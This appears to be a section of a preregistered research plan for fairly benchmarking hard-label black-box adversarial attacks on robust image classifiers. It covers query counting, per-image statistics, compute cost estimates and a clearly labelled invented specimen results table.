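The experimenters publish this plan and the list of images before they run the test. The list should be in random order, so that a group with less computing power can use the first 500 images and still have a random sample. A claim about robust models in general requires tests on at least two models. A ConvNeXt and a network trained at a larger radius would be good additions.

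Every attack gets the same tuning budget, although RayS needs little tuning. The experimenters choose one setting for each attack, use it on both models, and also publish the results for the settings they rejected.

Researchers should also check each implementation before the main test by trying to reproduce a published success rate on a standard network. This might have caught HopSkipJump's odd results in the DPAttack comparison. Ma and colleagues have released code for all their baselines, and Liu and colleagues have released theirs too, so researchers can run two implementations of some attacks on the same images.

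A small program between the attack and the model should count the queries. It returns only labels, adds one for every image it receives and stops replying after 10,000. The total then includes the queries an attack uses to find a starting direction or choose a square size.

The same program tests each attack's current direction at the main radius after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and counts each test as a query. This check matters most for ADBA, which can succeed without recording the success. After the attack ends, the program confirms that the final image has valid pixel values, lies within the radius and is misclassified.

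For each image i, let aᵢ be the share of DPAttack's runs that break it and bᵢ the share of ADBA's runs that do. The lead is the average of the differences dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ over n images, and an approximate 95% interval is

$$\bar d\ \pm\ 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. With one run per attack, every dᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, and McNemar's test is an alternative. The formula treats the seeds as part of one result per image, so three runs on 1,000 images don't pass for a sample of 3,000.

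The released file has one row for each image, model, attack and seed, at most 36,000 in all. Each row gives the query at which the attack first came within each radius and the distance it had reached at each budget. Carlini and colleagues also ask for results per image, but to measure the model's robustness by counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Readers could use the file for that too, or to compare any other pair of attacks.

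Attacks that use surrogates, such as Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT, belong in a separate table, where they all use the same surrogates. That table should also include attacks without surrogates as baselines, because extra information doesn't guarantee a better attack. Suya and colleagues found that SignFlip, which uses only labels, mostly beat two attacks that also used the model's confidence in its top class.

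### What it would cost

The largest possible number of queries is

$$1{,}000\times10{,}000\times6\times3\times2=360\text{ million},$$

for 1,000 images, 10,000 queries per image, six attacks, three seeds and two models. At an assumed speed of 5,000 images a second, this takes 20 hours. Each additional model adds up to ten hours, and tuning adds up to 96 million queries, or about five hours. RayS and ADBA make no random choices, so running them once instead of three times cuts the main test to 280 million queries and about 16 hours.

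Stopping an attack on each image as soon as it succeeds saves few queries on a robust model, because an attack that fails on 80% of the images still uses at least 80% of the maximum number of queries.

The assumed speed depends on attacking many images at once. Most queries in an attack depend on the result of an earlier one, so a graphics processor that handles one image at a time is mostly idle. Ma and colleagues measured 112 seconds for 10,000 Sign-OPT queries on a ResNet-101, or about 90 queries a second. At that speed, 360 million queries would take 47 days. The 20-hour estimate is also rough because a large transformer would run more slowly than a ResNet.

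Programming may take longer than testing. Some of the researchers behind the 2019 checklist spent five times as long re-implementing a set of published defences as they did attacking them.

If computing is scarce, it is better to cut other parts of the experiment than the number of images. With three attacks (DPAttack, ADBA and RayS), one seed and a budget of 1,000 queries per image, testing 1,000 images on two models takes at most 6 million queries. That is 20 minutes at 5,000 images a second, or about 19 hours at the slower speed. Saving as much by cutting only the number of images would leave just 17 to test.

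Even the smallest test should use separate images for tuning, name its main comparison in advance and save the results for each image, since these steps take little or no extra work. If the test has to be smaller, it can drop repeated runs with different seeds first, because they don't replace testing on more images. It should drop the longer query budget only if the claim is about early success, because some attacks, like ARS-OPT on CLIP, take the lead late.

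### A specimen result

The table shows how the results might look for a new attack, N, and an older one, B. All the figures are invented. The first row is the main comparison, and the radius is 4/255 throughout.

| Model | Queries | Attack B | Attack N | Lead of N (95% interval) | White-box ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1,000 | 21.0% | 23.4% | 2.4 points (1.0 to 3.8) | 43.0% |
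| WideResNet-50-2 | 10,000 | 27.5% | 28.2% | 0.7 points (−0.5 to 1.9) | 43.0% |
| Swin-B | 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 0.6 points (−0.3 to 1.5) | 26.0% |
| Swin-B | 10,000 | 12.4% | 12.3% | −0.1 points (−1.0 to 0.8) | 26.0% |

In the first row, the differences between the attacks have a standard deviation of 0.225 across the 1,000 images. The standard error is therefore 0.71 points, which gives the interval of 1.4 points either side of the lead.

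These figures would justify writing, "On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2, at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and 1,000 queries, attack N broke 2.4 percentage points more images than attack B (95% interval 1.0 to 3.8), but we found no clear lead at 10,000 queries or on Swin-B." They would not justify claiming that N outperforms B on robust models, or that the two attacks are equally good on Swin-B, where the interval at 1,000 queries still includes a lead of 1.5 points.
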